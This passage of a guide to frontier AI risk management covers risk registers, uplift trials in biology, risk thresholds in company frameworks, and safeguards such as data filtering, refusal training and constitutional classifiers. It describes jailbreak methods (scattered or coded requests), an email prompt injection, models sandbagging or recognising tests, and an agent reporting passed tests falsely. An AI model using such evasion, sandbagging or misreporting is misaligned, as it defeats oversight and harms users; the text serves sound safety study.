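A team without five months to spare can use the Structured What-If Technique, a guided brainstorm. The organiser offers prompts such as "timing" or "amount", and the group turns them into questions, such as "What if the new model goes live a day before its filter?"

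### Red teaming and past incidents

Once a working model exists, testers can look for risks that nobody imagined. In open-ended red teaming, they try to make the model cause harm, pursuing anything odd instead of following a fixed set of questions. They need time, the tools that real users will have, and a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible, because a refusal can hide an ability that a jailbreak would expose. The team adds the behaviours that testers observe to the register, then measures them with capability tests and uplift studies.

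The Code of Practice requires some open-ended testing and treats 20 working days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. More time helps only up to a point, since testers tend to find problems in the subjects and languages they know. They also see one conversation at a time, so they can miss a bias that appears only across many rankings of job applicants.

Records of past incidents can reveal some of what testers miss. Public collections include the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and a developer also has its own records of complaints and near misses. The most useful exercise is to check, for each incident, whether any scenario in the register would have led the team to expect it. If none would, the team can write the missing scenario.

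These databases contain only accidents that have already happened. Ziosi and colleagues warn that many of them depend on voluntary reports and may reflect public attention more than frequency or severity. For example, a chatbot that insults a celebrity will make the news, but a tenant whom a screening tool wrongly rejects may never learn that AI was involved.

### The procedure in the EU Code of Practice

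The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out a procedure for much of the work of identifying risks. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to the few developers whose models count as posing "systemic risk" under the AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed only this chapter.

Every signatory must consider four risks, whatever its model does:

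- attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, for instance because the model makes a weapon easier to build;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure;
- harmful manipulation, where someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

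The signatory must then look for further risks by listing possible harms to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code gives examples, including major accidents, damage to mental health, discrimination and the concentration of power. The signatory must also consider outside information, serious incidents, near misses and what it knows about similar models. Outside information can come from literature reviews, forecasts, expert panels or interviews with people the model might affect.

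Next, the signatory examines where each risk could come from. The code lists three groups of possible sources. Capabilities are what the model can do, such as writing malicious code. Propensities are what it tends to do, such as inventing facts. The third group covers the model's affordances, meaning what its set-up allows it to do, and its surroundings. This group includes access to tools, the number of users, the degree of human oversight and how easily someone could remove the safeguards.

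Finally, the signatory decides which risks on its list are systemic, and writes scenarios for those and for the four compulsory risks. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely through the products that depend on the model. The signatory has more reason to include a risk if it could develop quickly, be irreversible or allow a few people to cause great harm.

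The procedure therefore starts with a long list of risks and then removes many of them. Bias in hiring would probably make the first list, since discrimination is one of the code's own examples. But much weaker models show the same bias, so a developer could argue that it is not specific to advanced abilities and drop it. That may be reasonable for a code about systemic risk, because other laws deal with discrimination, but the shorter list is not a full account of how the model could harm people.

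The code also lets the developer decide how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, requiring only that the number and detail be "appropriate". A company could try to comply with one vague paragraph per risk. The main check is that, before putting the model on the market, the developer must describe to the EU's AI Office how it searched for risks, what it found, and how it assumed people would use the model.

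### How the search fails

A developer in a hurry may rely entirely on another company's published list of risks. Safety frameworks do resemble one another, but this does not prove copying, because companies learn about the same dangers from the same experts and regulations. A copied list is recognisable because it would fit any model equally well. For example, a risk register for a robot's control model was not written for that robot if it covers phishing emails and bioweapons but leaves out the risk of the robot's arm hitting a bystander.

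Developers also tend to concentrate on harms that are easy to test. Touzet and colleagues found that public attempts to quantify AI risk depend more on which measurements are available than on which scenarios matter most. Murray and colleagues faced this problem when they found no suitable benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for social engineering, or tricking people. They instead estimated its effects from two benchmarks of technical hacking, which they acknowledge is a limitation.

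Some important risks have no good test, so a risk register with a test score beside every entry is probably incomplete. An accurate register includes these risks and notes that they lack a good test. *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2023) advised developers to keep track of important risks that they could not yet measure.

Risks from combining a model with tools are harder to notice, because each part may look harmless. Suppose an assistant can read a user's email and pay bills. A stranger emails the user hidden instructions to pay a false invoice, and the assistant obeys. Testing the two abilities separately would not reveal the problem. Ziosi and colleagues find that many companies' frameworks focus on what a model can do and tends to do, and cover its tools and surroundings less systematically.

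Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) identifies threats by considering together the environment where the model runs, the source of the threat and the ability that makes the harm possible. Its seven risk areas include collusion between AI systems, which most taxonomies omit. A risk register that predates a model's newest tool is a warning sign. If a company gave its model a payment tool in March but last updated the register in January, it probably hasn't considered the risks of combining the model with that tool.

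The last common failure is to treat a product's intended use as a description of how people will use it. A company may intend its voice-copying model for audiobooks, but someone will use it to telephone a grandmother in her grandson's voice and ask for money. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. The failure often shows in wording such as "Users must not impersonate others", which is a rule for customers rather than a risk scenario, which would describe who is likely to break the rule, how, and what the victim would lose.

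Ziosi and colleagues count foreseeable misuse and the neglect of existing tools among the field's open problems, but classify both as failures to apply existing knowledge, which developers could correct now. They consider other problems harder because established methods do not fully fit them. Nobody can reliably identify unprecedented events, and existing techniques capture complex interactions poorly. Many harms also appear only after other firms have built products on the model, so its developer cannot find every risk of a particular application in advance.

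Existing safeguards can make it harder to identify risks, because people tend to stop thinking about a risk once they have noted that, for example, a filter blocks it. But many AI safeguards are too new to have much of a track record in real use.

No team can prove that its list of risks is complete, so the best available evidence of the list's quality is the harms it missed. Each time a tester, a user or a journalist finds a harm that isn't on the list, the developer can record it and ask which method should have caught it. If most of the missed harms involve tools, for example, the next search should start there. If no missed harms are reported, that is reassuring only if people outside the team have had the chance to look for them and an easy way to report them.

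## How to measure what the model adds to a risk and set a threshold

A risk register lists the ways a model could contribute to harm, but the developer still has to find out how large each contribution would be. An amateur fraudster who wants a firm to pay a false invoice already has a search engine, translation software and plenty of old scam emails to copy. The model adds to the risk only to the extent that he does better with it than with those tools, and this difference is called the model's uplift.

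The size of the uplift depends on what the model is compared with. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) recommends comparing it with the most easily accessible alternative, in this case the internet. A developer that compares each model only with the one before it may find a small difference every time and miss a large total increase. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) avoids this by using as its baseline what people could do with only the best AI models of 2023.

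### From question sets to trials with people

Tests of uplift range from cheap exam questions, which are far removed from a real attack, to trials with people, which are much closer to one but slow and expensive. Anthropic used the whole range of tests on Claude Opus 4 in 2025, and its results show how much a developer can learn from each kind.

Question sets test what a model knows. On the strictest version of the Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions combine text and images, human experts average 22.1%. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had already scored higher than that, so Anthropic learned little about Opus 4 from another score above the expert average. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had rapidly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests in this field, but not on the virology test.

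A high score also doesn't prove uplift. Schuett, Williams and colleagues note in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* that a model may have memorised the answers, and that users may fail to draw out its abilities or benefit from them. Low scores are more informative, because a model that fails basic questions is unlikely to guide anyone through a complex project.

In an agent task, the model uses software tools to complete a long piece of work. Anthropic ran two such tasks in virology and decided in advance how to interpret the scores. A score below 50% would count against the need for stronger safeguards, a score above 80% would count in favour, and anything in between would mean that more evidence was needed. With five attempts at each task, Claude Opus 4 scored 83% and 72%, while the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%.

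The number of attempts can greatly change the result. On a separate set of creative biology questions, Opus 4 averaged 45% but scored 81% when Anthropic counted only the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker couldn't tell which of the 30 answers was right. When success is obvious, as in breaking into a computer, the best attempt would be the fairer measure.

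Partial success can also mislead. In one task, models had to design DNA fragments that would both assemble correctly and get past the screening DNA suppliers use. Every model met one requirement, but none met both.

Experts can probe for weaknesses that a marking scheme would miss. Biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte questioned Opus 4 over three days, in both its ordinary version and a "helpful-only" version not trained to refuse. They concluded that it substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a biological weapon, but still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. But this method relies on a few people's judgement. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of a later Anthropic assessment, notes that the human tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three commenting on chemical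 weapons.

Testing a helpful-only version prevents refusals from hiding what a model can do, but that version doesn't always perform best. On one of the virology tasks, the final versions of Anthropic's models outscored the helpful-only ones, so a developer should test both.

Controlled uplift trials directly measure how much a model helps people. One group works with the model, a similar group works without it, and assessors compare the results. Such trials are rare. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reviewed seven AI developers and found one such trial, at Anthropic.

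### Two biology trials

In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte marked the plans against a list of the key steps.

| Group | Average score | Compared with the control group |
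|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% (± 13) | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% (± 11) | 1.70 times |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% (± 13) | 2.53 times |

The model clearly improved the plans, but every participant still made at least one critical mistake. The groups were small, and a score of 63% does not mean a plan has a 63% chance of working. Anthropic acknowledges that written trials are a weak substitute for real attempts, which also depend on materials, persistence and tacit knowledge (practical skill that is hard to put into words).

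Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, tested that practical skill in a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory to complete five tasks. Together, the tasks modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in for a dangerous one. Staff gave participants safety training and a goal for each task but no instructions, and participants had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

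The trial randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These included Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were added late in the trial. The companies' safety classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges, were turned off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

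The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though chance could explain this. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

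So few participants completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It was designed for expected completion rates of 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the AI group. At the completion rate observed, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

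### Why the results differ

Both trials used Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, so a difference in model ability probably does not explain the gap. The scoring explains more of it. Deloitte gave partial credit for each part of a plan, while Hong and colleagues counted only people who finished every core task. One of those tasks required DNA that matched its target exactly. If Deloitte had passed only plans without a critical mistake, nobody in any group would have passed. When Hong and colleagues counted progress step by step, the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps, which looks much more like Anthropic's result.

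The work also differed. A chatbot can correct a written plan, but it cannot do the physical work of an experiment, and people in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and novices had trouble spotting the errors. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while the people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped.

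*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) supports this explanation. It tested novices on computer-based biology problems with no laboratory work, and access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On the virology test, their average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%. AI can therefore help novices a great deal with computer-based problems but much less with laboratory work.

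Anthropic had seen a hint of this in 2024, when it ran a pilot with eight people doing basic laboratory work and found no uplift. Everyone in the pilot did surprisingly well, including those without AI, which suggested that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many experts believed. The larger trial only partly supports that. Growing cells was easier for novices than expected, but assembling DNA and producing the virus were much harder.

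Neither trial measures what the models of late 2026 can do. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because newer models make fewer errors, people are getting better at using them, and other tools can automate some laboratory work. Their trial also did not cover obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory. A developer can reuse the design of either trial, but it needs a new result for a much stronger model.

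### Estimating the added harm

A trial gives an effect on one group of people doing one kind of work. To estimate what that means for the public, the developer also needs to know how many people will try, how many of them will get the model's help, and how bad a successful attack would be. A simple formula combines these:

> added harm = attempts × share of attempts the safeguards let through × added chance of success × harm per success

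As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people a year attempt a certain attack, and the model raises their chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. The added chance is 2 in 1,000. Without safeguards, the share of attempts that get through the model is 1, so the model adds 1,000 × 1 × 0.002 = 2 successful attacks a year. If each successful attack does €10 million of damage, the added harm is €20 million a year.

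The formula uses the *added* chance because a safeguard only takes away the model's help. Someone whose request is refused can still try with a search engine, and one in 1,000 of those attempts will succeed, so even a perfect safeguard would leave one attack a year in this example.

Changing one invented number at a time shows which of them matter:

| Case | Attempts a year | Share let through | Chance without and with the model | Added attacks a year |
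|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1,000 | All | 1 and 3 in 1,000 | 2 |
| Safeguards stop nine in ten | 1,000 | One in ten | 1 and 3 in 1,000 | 0.2 |
| More people try | 10,000 | All | 1 and 3 in 1,000 | 20 |
| A much harder attack | 1,000 | All | 1 and 3 in a million | 0.002 |

The model triples the chance of success in both the first and last rows, but in the last row it adds only a thousandth as many attacks. To judge how dangerous a model is from a figure such as "2.53 times", a developer therefore also needs to know how often people succeed without the model, which is usually unknown for rare and terrible attacks.

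The formula also assumes that the same people would have tried without the model. If the model's help leads another 200 people to try, their whole chance of success counts as added harm, because they would otherwise have done nothing. If that chance is 3 in 1,000 for each person, they add 0.6 attacks a year to the starting case.

Other companies' models complicate the comparison further. If a rival's model already raises the chance of success to 2 in 1,000, a new model that raises it to 3 in 1,000 adds only one attack a year. That is the new model's marginal risk, and it fairly measures what this one release changes. But if every company subtracts the danger others have already created, each can report a small addition while the total keeps growing. To address this, Anthropic's policy requires the company to acknowledge when a model's risk is high in absolute terms. If a marginal-risk argument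 plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve it.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Once a developer has an estimate, it needs a limit to compare the estimate with. A risk threshold sets that limit by the probability and severity of harm, such as "no more than one added attack a year". A capability threshold sets the limit by what the model can do and which safeguards would then be adequate, such as "if the model can guide a novice through these tasks, it needs strong filters".

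The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommended risk thresholds in the first public draft of NIST AI 800-1, its guidance on preventing misuse. Developers would estimate a model's risk and release the model only if the estimate was below their limit. Schuett and colleagues, who work mainly at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), objected that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to base release decisions on. In the invented example, if nobody knows whether 100 or 10,000 people will attempt an attack, the same test result could mean 0.2 added attacks a year or 20.

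Capability thresholds avoid much of this problem, because a developer can test an ability more reliably than it can predict a crime. But they can be arbitrary. A company could require filters at a score of 80% on some biology test without being able to explain why 80% is dangerous and 70% is not. Risk thresholds are better grounded, since they refer to the harm people care about.

Schuett and colleagues therefore recommend using both, with the risk threshold helping to set the capability threshold. In the invented example, a company might accept at most one added attack a year. With 1,000 attempts and no safeguards, the model may then raise the chance of success by at most 1 in 1,000, from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. Experts decide which result in an uplift trial would suggest that the model had reached that point, and the company writes that result into its framework before testing. Reviewers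 then compare a model's test results with the written threshold. The company needs the rough estimate of the number of attackers only when it sets or revises that threshold.

The guess still affects the outcome, but everyone can see and debate it before a release depends on it. Deciding how much risk to accept is a separate problem with no settled method. Schuett and colleagues suggest several approaches, including borrowing limits from other industries, weighing harms against benefits and asking the public.

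### The thresholds in company frameworks

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds in each of three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model is "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. High models need safeguards before deployment, and Critical models also need them during development. OpenAI thought Astra might have reached the Critical level.

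The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. The company regularly tests its models and aims to detect when one is approaching a level. A model that reaches a level needs stronger protection against theft of its weights, and a safety case before its public release. For the AI research levels, large-scale use inside the company can also require a safety case.

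Shanghai AI Lab uses a traffic-light system. Below a "yellow line", a model is suitable for routine deployment with monitoring. Above it, the model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. Crossing the "red line" means suspending development, deployment or both until the risk is under control.

Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026, and the company's policy page, last updated on 2 December, still lists it as the current version. The policy has four thresholds, and for each it separates what Anthropic plans to do from what Anthropic thinks every leading developer should do.

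| What the model can do | What Anthropic plans | What it recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain known types of chemical or biological weapon and use them | Filters, exemptions for trusted users, tests for jailbreaks and security against theft | A strong argument that individuals and small teams are not much more likely to cause catastrophe |
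| Replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to create a new weapon of this kind | At least the same protections over a wider range of uses, plus advice to policymakers on the most worrying routes | The same argument, to a standard that covers well-funded attackers |
| Carry out sabotage from a position of trust, for instance inside an AI company | Regular public reports on the models' abilities, tendencies and monitoring | A strong argument that the models will not make a later catastrophe much more likely |
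| Automate AI research, or greatly speed it up | Research into much stronger security, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests and outside review of its risk reports | Protection against the best-equipped states, the company's own staff and the models themselves |

None of Anthropic's four thresholds covers cyberattacks, the area where OpenAI's framework had its greatest effect in 2026. Anthropic restricts its models' cyber abilities in practice, but this policy does not set a level at which it must do so.

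The separation between plans and recommendations is recent. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The February 2026 version replaced that promise. Anthropic argued that if careful companies stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the world may be less safe. Anthropic still promises to delay when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The argument has some force, but the change weakens the threshold when competition gives a company the strongest reason to ignore it.

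Anthropic's policy also doesn't specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, because the company thinks the field is changing too fast. This makes it easier for the company to use new evidence, but harder for outsiders to tell whether it has applied its own rule.

The threshold for AI research is the most precise. One way to meet it is for progress to reach twice its usual pace, with automation plausibly the main cause. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better methods make AI development nine times as effective in a normal year. At twice that pace, one year would bring two years of progress, making development 81 times (9 × 9) as effective. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily be enough.

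In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold based on its expectations for future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a day earlier the company had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because a threshold can apply to a company's expected progress as well as to a finished model. Acting on the forecast is sensible here because several of the planned measures, such as new kinds of security, take a long time to build.

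### When tests cannot rule out danger

Test results often fall between clearly safe and clearly dangerous. For its planning trial, Anthropic had decided that uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that five times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53 times. Although this was below the lower limit, Anthropic judged it too close to that limit to rule out the need for stronger safeguards and released the model with them.

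That was reasonable given how rough the measurement was. With so few people in each group, another trial could easily have produced a figure above 2.8. The trial also could not have shown uplift of five times, the upper limit, because the control group averaged 25% and even perfect plans from everyone using the model would have scored only four times as high.

The company has reason to add safeguards without proof that they are needed, because people could die if it leaves out necessary ones, whereas unnecessary ones would mean that some biologists are wrongly refused until it relaxes them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* adds that applying the higher standard early let the company develop and test its protections before it was certain it needed them.

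The same reasoning would be hard to justify for a minor harm. Nobody can rule out that a model will occasionally help a student cheat on homework, but imposing strict account checks for that reason would do more harm than good. Being unable to rule out a harm is a good reason to act when the harm would be catastrophic, the evidence is close to the threshold and the safeguard affects few legitimate users.

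Acting on uncertainty can also become an excuse for poor testing. A company that has done no useful tests can't rule out any risk, and it may keep its restrictions for years because nobody has defined what would lift them. Shanghai AI Lab could not rule out that most of the models it examined had crossed its yellow line for biology and chemistry, but it added that any stronger claim would need detailed threat modelling and deeper tests. A developer that acts on uncertainty should likewise state what test result would change its decision.

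The laboratory trial shows how hard it is to get such a result. Its upper estimate of 2.62 times for a typical task is just below Anthropic's limit of 2.8, which is somewhat reassuring about mid-2025 models. But a real attack involves many tasks in a row, and modest gains on each could add up to a larger gain overall.

### Models that recognise tests

All of this evidence depends on the model behaving in tests as it would in use. A model that recognises a test could look safer than it is, either by performing worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or by behaving better than usual.

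Bengio and colleagues report that models recognise tests more often than they used to. Suppose a developer runs 100 tests of how a model chooses to behave, for example whether it sabotages its user's work, and the model suspects a test in 95 of them. Only the other five results would show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. The suspicions would not prove that the model acted differently in the 95, or that it hid any knowledge of biology.

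Test awareness weakens reassuring results much more than alarming ones. If a model sabotages a task or designs a working cyberattack during a test, it has shown that it can, whether or not it suspected a test. If it does neither, the developer has to ask whether the model was unable, unwilling or cautious because it suspected a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its own assessment that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

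A model is probably less likely to recognize an uplift trial as a test than a question set. A novice in a trial might ask why her cells are dying, as any student would, whereas a list of 33 questions about biological weapons looks like an exam. A developer can also make its test tasks resemble real work, compare results when the model does and does not mention a test, or fine-tune a copy to do its best on dangerous tasks.

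If doubts remain about a low score, the developer should give it less weight and rely more on evidence that does not depend on the model's cooperation. For example, an AI agent without access to a company's payment system cannot use it to send money, however well the agent hides its abilities. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic's policy also calls for analysts to consider that the models may have manipulated the evidence about their own safety, because they might produce much of it.

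## The kinds of safeguard and what each can stop

For most risks, a developer can choose from several safeguards. The *Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop the most advanced models, sorts these safeguards into five families. A developer can limit what the model can do, shape how it behaves, detect and interrupt dangerous use, control access, or help people outside the company defend themselves.

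The Forum had weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI in mind, so its families of safeguards fit those dangers better than a biased ranking of job applicants. They also leave out how a company organises itself. MIT's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) collected 831 proposed measures from 13 documents and classed only 12% as technical or security controls. Adding access management, staged release and monitoring, which it counted separately, brings the share to about 22%. Most of the rest concerned testing, management and disclosure.

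GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (Duan, Kara and colleagues, August 2026) reviews leading developers' current practices. Four of the five practices it describes fall into the Forum's first four families: filtering the training data, post-training, monitoring and access control. The fifth, evaluation before deployment, does not stop anyone by itself but helps a developer set the conditions of release.

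### Limiting what the model can do

Data filtering relies on the fact that a model cannot explain something it never learned and cannot work out. Before pretraining, the developer searches the data for keywords linked to a dangerous subject and runs the matching documents through a classifier. The developer then removes the documents the classifier scores as dangerous and trains the model on the rest of the data.

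Filtering training data resists jailbreaks better than a refusal does, because clever wording cannot extract knowledge the model lacks. But a user can supply that knowledge by pasting a scientific paper into the conversation or connecting the model to a search engine. Filtering therefore hinders novices more than experts, because novices don't know which paper to look for. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a model may piece together a dangerous method from harmless facts, for instance by combining general chemistry with unrelated optimisation techniques.

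Mistakes in filtering are expensive because the developer learns whether a filter worked only after training a model on the filtered data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes filtering experiments as costly, error-prone and slow to give feedback. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026), which warns that censors could use the same techniques, notes that only well-resourced organisations can filter the data and retrain a large model from scratch.

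Filtering training data can also make a model less useful to legitimate users. Research on pathogens helps a model assist with vaccines, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) stresses that cyber skills serve defenders too. Filtering therefore suits narrow knowledge that few people need, but is a poor fit for general programming skill. Filtering individual tokens (words or parts of words) may reduce the loss, since *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* reports that it improves on filtering whole documents. Filtering also appeals to developers of downloadable models because *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found it resistant to tampering, though the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found that its effects do not always survive fine-tuning.

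Unlearning is meant to achieve the same result after training. The developer trains the model to do worse on examples of the dangerous subject, while also training it on ordinary material to preserve its other abilities. This takes much less compute than retraining from scratch. However, *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) draws on earlier research to explain that abilities are difficult to define, to trace to particular data and to remove without side effects. Many methods only mask the knowledge. If a little further training on the subject brings back far more than the new examples contained, the model probably never lost it.

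A third possibility is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. A company could use it to make a model that is good at medical diagnosis but knows little about weapons. The company would then need a separate model for each field, and researchers do not yet know how easily users could rebuild the missing abilities. The Forum treats both unlearning and distillation as exploratory, and reported in 2025 that developers relied more on protections around a finished model.

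### Shaping how the model behaves

Refusal training, a form of safety fine-tuning, teaches the model not to use its knowledge for certain purposes, but doesn't remove that knowledge. The developer writes example requests, pairing harmful ones with refusals and harmless ones on similar subjects with helpful answers, and trains the model to imitate these responses. The model then produces several answers to each of a new set of requests. People, or another AI model given written principles, choose the best answer, and reinforcement learning makes similar answers more likely.

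Training a model to refuse harmful requests adds almost nothing to the cost of running it, since the behaviour is part of the weights. The training covers any subject in its examples, and it stops people who ask for something harmful without trying to get around the refusal. Its main burden on legitimate users is over-refusal. If the developer trains the model too hard against drug abuse, a nurse who asks about a fatal dose may get no answer.

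Refusal training is weak against people who keep trying, because they can rephrase a request, divide it into innocent-looking steps or present it as part of a story. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Claude model relying on this training blocked only 14% of a set of jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons. The set included only attempts that had worked on a model without such training, so the figure describes skilled attacks and not ordinary harmful requests. Fine-tuning is a bigger threat, because a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo the training.

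The developer of an agent that works alone also wants to shape the agent's goals, which is harder to verify. If reviewers reward a programming agent for reporting that all its tests passed, it may learn to write such reports rather than to fix the program. The Forum warns that a model could behave well during training to avoid further changes, and that developers lack reliable ways to measure whether this kind of training has worked.

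### Detecting and interrupting dangerous use

A developer that cannot rely on the model to refuse can use separate software to check the request, the answer or both. When the software flags a danger, the response depends on how serious it looks. The system may block an answer, end the session or send the exchange to a person for review. In severe cases, the company may contact the police.

The easiest detector to build is a general language model prompted to classify text as harmful or harmless. However, running a large model on every message is slow and expensive. A purpose-trained classifier takes longer to develop but needs less computing power to run. Human reviewers are better at judging ambiguous cases, but they cannot keep up with millions of conversations, and users may object to strangers reading them.

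The best published measurements concern the purpose-trained kind, and most come from two papers by Anthropic's staff. Sharma and colleagues built their system in four steps:

1. They wrote a "constitution", a list in plain language of what the classifiers should block and allow. Explaining school chemistry was on the permitted list, for example, and purifying restricted chemicals was on the forbidden one.
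2. A model without refusal training wrote requests and answers to match both lists.
3. Software translated and reworded these examples and wrapped some of them in known jailbreaks, while another model invented new attacks.
4. The researchers trained two classifiers on the results, one for requests and one for answers.

After each token the model writes, the answer classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a limit. To cover a new danger, the company can edit the constitution and generate fresh training examples.

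Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten dangerous questions. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten, even when an answer counted if it had only half the detail an unprotected model gave. One report seemed to, but a programming error had let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier flagged the output, which shows that a classifier also depends on the surrounding software to stop the output in time.

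That prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have sold it. The researchers then built an improved version for chemical weapons and tested it on kinds of jailbreak that were not in its training data. It blocked over 95% of the attempts, while the model alone blocked 14%. On 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 4 extra refusals per 1,000 conversations. Running the model with it took 23.7% more computation.

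The paper's two main results therefore belong to different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the strict prototype, while the practical version was tested with ready-made attacks and not by people who could adapt to it. The added refusals were few on average but more noticeable among questions about chemistry. A version of the improved system whose constitution also covered biological, nuclear and radiological weapons had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on ordinary traffic.

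Some attackers succeeded in part by asking an innocent-sounding version of a forbidden question, or by getting very long answers that earned marks for their length. Sharma and colleagues concluded that these attackers had mostly exploited the grading. That is plausible for the long answers, but an innocent-sounding question that yields the same dangerous facts has still got past the safeguard.

### Cheaper classifiers and signals inside the model

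In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two gaps in the original design. An attacker could scatter the pieces of a forbidden question through harmless text, such as a long computer program, and ask the model to reassemble them, and the request classifier would miss the question. An attacker could also have the model answer in code words, such as food flavourings in place of chemicals, which the answer classifier could not interpret without seeing the request.

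Such attacks also make the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. Since some attacks reduce capability less than others, somebody may find one that reduces it even less than these two.

To close the gaps, Cunningham and colleagues used an exchange classifier, which checks each part of the answer together with the request. It was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run than the original pair. They reduced the cost by adding a smaller classifier that checked everything first and passed about 10% of traffic to the larger one. A false alarm from the smaller classifier led only to a closer check, so they could make it very sensitive without refusing more users.

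For the final version, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the small classifier with a probe. As a model processes text, it produces large sets of intermediate numbers, called activations. A probe multiplies these numbers by learned values and adds up the results to give a danger score. Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds very little computation. They calculate that a probe on a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion operations per token, more than 20,000 times as many.

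One odd word can make the probe's score jump, so the researchers averaged the score over several tokens. In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether the exchange is blocked. The next table compares the four systems. It counts a jailbreak as serious if it produced answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

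| System | Computing cost, with the original design as 100 | Serious jailbreaks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
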